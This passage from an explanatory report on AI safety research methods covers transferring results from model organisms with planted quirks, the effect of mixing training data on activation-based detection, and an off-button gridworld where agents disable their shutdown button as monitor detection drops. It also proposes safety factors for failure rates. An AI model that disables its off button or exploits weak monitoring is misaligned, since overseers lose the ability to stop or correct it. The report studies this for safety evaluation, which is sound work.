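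The effect of mixing unrelated text into a model organism's training data more clearly failed to transfer. Earlier researchers had found that mixing reliably made planted behaviour harder to read from internal activity, and they recommended it as a way to make organisms more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues compared eight pairs of organisms, with one in each pair trained with unrelated data and the other without. With mixing, the activation oracle did substantially worse in two pairs, substantially better in two, and about the same in four.

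Wang and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary conversations could also do harm. Their medical organisms showed almost no obvious traces in their internal activity before mixing, so there was little to remove. But the added conversations made the organisms' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the organisms picked up the style of the added text. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing unless there is another reason to do it.

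Rankings of training methods can also fail to transfer. When Szablewski and colleagues repeated their experiment with a different base model of similar size, the order of the methods stayed much the same for the Italian-food quirk but changed substantially for the cake quirk. Because rankings can change between two small models, a ranking from small models is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on large ones.

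### How to test whether a result carries over

Researchers can check whether a result carries over by repeating the test in increasingly realistic settings. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with simplified simulations, then moving to an isolated but realistic test, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and finally full deployment with monitoring. If a result changes between stages, researchers should find out why before going further. Reid and colleagues also warn that the extra oversight in a pilot can hide problems that appear only when oversight is reduced.

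Such a series limits the harm from a failure but doesn't explain the failure well, because many things change between stages. Researchers can explain it better by treating realism as a parameter and varying one feature at a time. In the off-button gridworld, a researcher could lower the monitor's detection rate from 100% to 60% in steps of 10 points. With a 20-point penalty, disabling the button raises the agent's expected reward when detection falls below 90%, so failures should become more common around that point. If they do, the researcher has found a condition that any realistic system would have to meet.

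Features can also matter in combination. Suppose the researcher adds imperfect detection, a second way to disable the button, longer routes and a button that moves between episodes. Testing every combination of these four features takes 16 versions of the world. With 20 training runs each, that is 320 runs, or about 35 hours at the speed of Reveron-Fonseca's laptop experiment. An effect that appears in all 16 versions has passed a much harder test than one that appears across 320 runs in the original world.

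Researchers can learn more from moving to a larger system if they write down their predictions first. They should state how large the penalty's effect will be, where it will disappear, and what result would count against the explanation, because a prediction that the penalty will help somewhat is too easy to satisfy. Suppose researchers use the toy results to predict the direction of eight differences in the larger system. If the predictions were independent and each had an even chance of being right, the chance of getting all eight right by luck would be 1 in 256.

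Researchers can also test an effect in several dissimilar environments. An effect found in a gridworld, a robot simulation and a text-based office task is less likely to depend on a quirk of one design than an effect found in three gridworlds with different walls. For a claim about environments in general, the environment is the unit of replication. If a penalty works in all five environments tested, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of environments where it fails is still 45%. That limit assumes that researchers drew the five at random from the environments of interest, but they usually choose environments by hand, often because the method seems likely to work there.

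### Multiplying the failure rate by a safety factor

A developer may have to decide whether to release a system before these tests are complete. Reid and colleagues suggest using a safety factor to allow for differences between simulation and deployment, much as engineers design a beam to carry several times its expected load. The developer multiplies the failure rate *p* from a simulation of a specific real system by a factor *n*, and uses *p* × *n* as the likely rate in deployment. The factor can be small for a well-validated simulation of a restricted setting, but must be larger for a simulation of a complex setting.

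The proposal is useful because it discourages people from treating a simulated failure rate as a forecast. But the advice to use larger factors when confidence is lower isn't enough to decide whether *n* should be 2 or 200. A value is easiest to justify when the same failure occurs in simulation and deployment, and only the frequency of opportunities for it differs. Suppose an agent disables its button only when the button is beside the starting point, and is equally likely to do so in that situation in simulation and deployment. If the button is beside the starting point in 1% of simulated episodes and 5% of real ones, *n* should be 5.

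Multiplication works badly when a change in conditions alters the agent's incentives. In the invented map from the section on parameter sweeps, the effect of raising the share of episodes with a button press from 50% to 70% depended heavily on the penalty.

| Penalty | Unsafe agents out of 20, presses in 50% of episodes | Unsafe agents out of 20, presses in 70% of episodes | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
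| 0 | 17 | 19 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 13 | 17 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 30 | 0 | 2 | None |

No single factor describes this change. At a penalty of 30, the observed failure rate is zero, so multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. The developer could multiply the upper limit on the failure rate instead, but after 20 runs without a failure that limit is 14%, and a factor of 10 would give an impossible 140%. After 300 such runs, the limit is 1% and the same factor gives 10%, which is more useful if the factor is right.

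The best evidence for a factor would come from earlier systems whose failure rates researchers had measured both in simulation and in use. Suppose a developer has ten such systems, and the deployment rate is typically three times the simulated rate. If the ratios follow a lognormal distribution and typically vary by another factor of three in either direction, multiplying the next system's simulated rate by about 25 would give an upper bound on its deployment rate with 95% confidence. The factor is much larger than 3 because the next system may be worse than average and ten systems give only a rough estimate of the spread.

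This calculation assumes that the next system resembles the previous ten. If it is much more capable, or the first to recognise that it is being tested, the old ratios may not apply. *The Singapore Consensus* predicts that better measurement will reduce the need for large safety margins, which is plausible where developers can collect such pairs. Where they can't, the factor is a judgement, and a report should give *p*, *n* and the reasons for *n* separately so that readers can substitute their own value of *n*.
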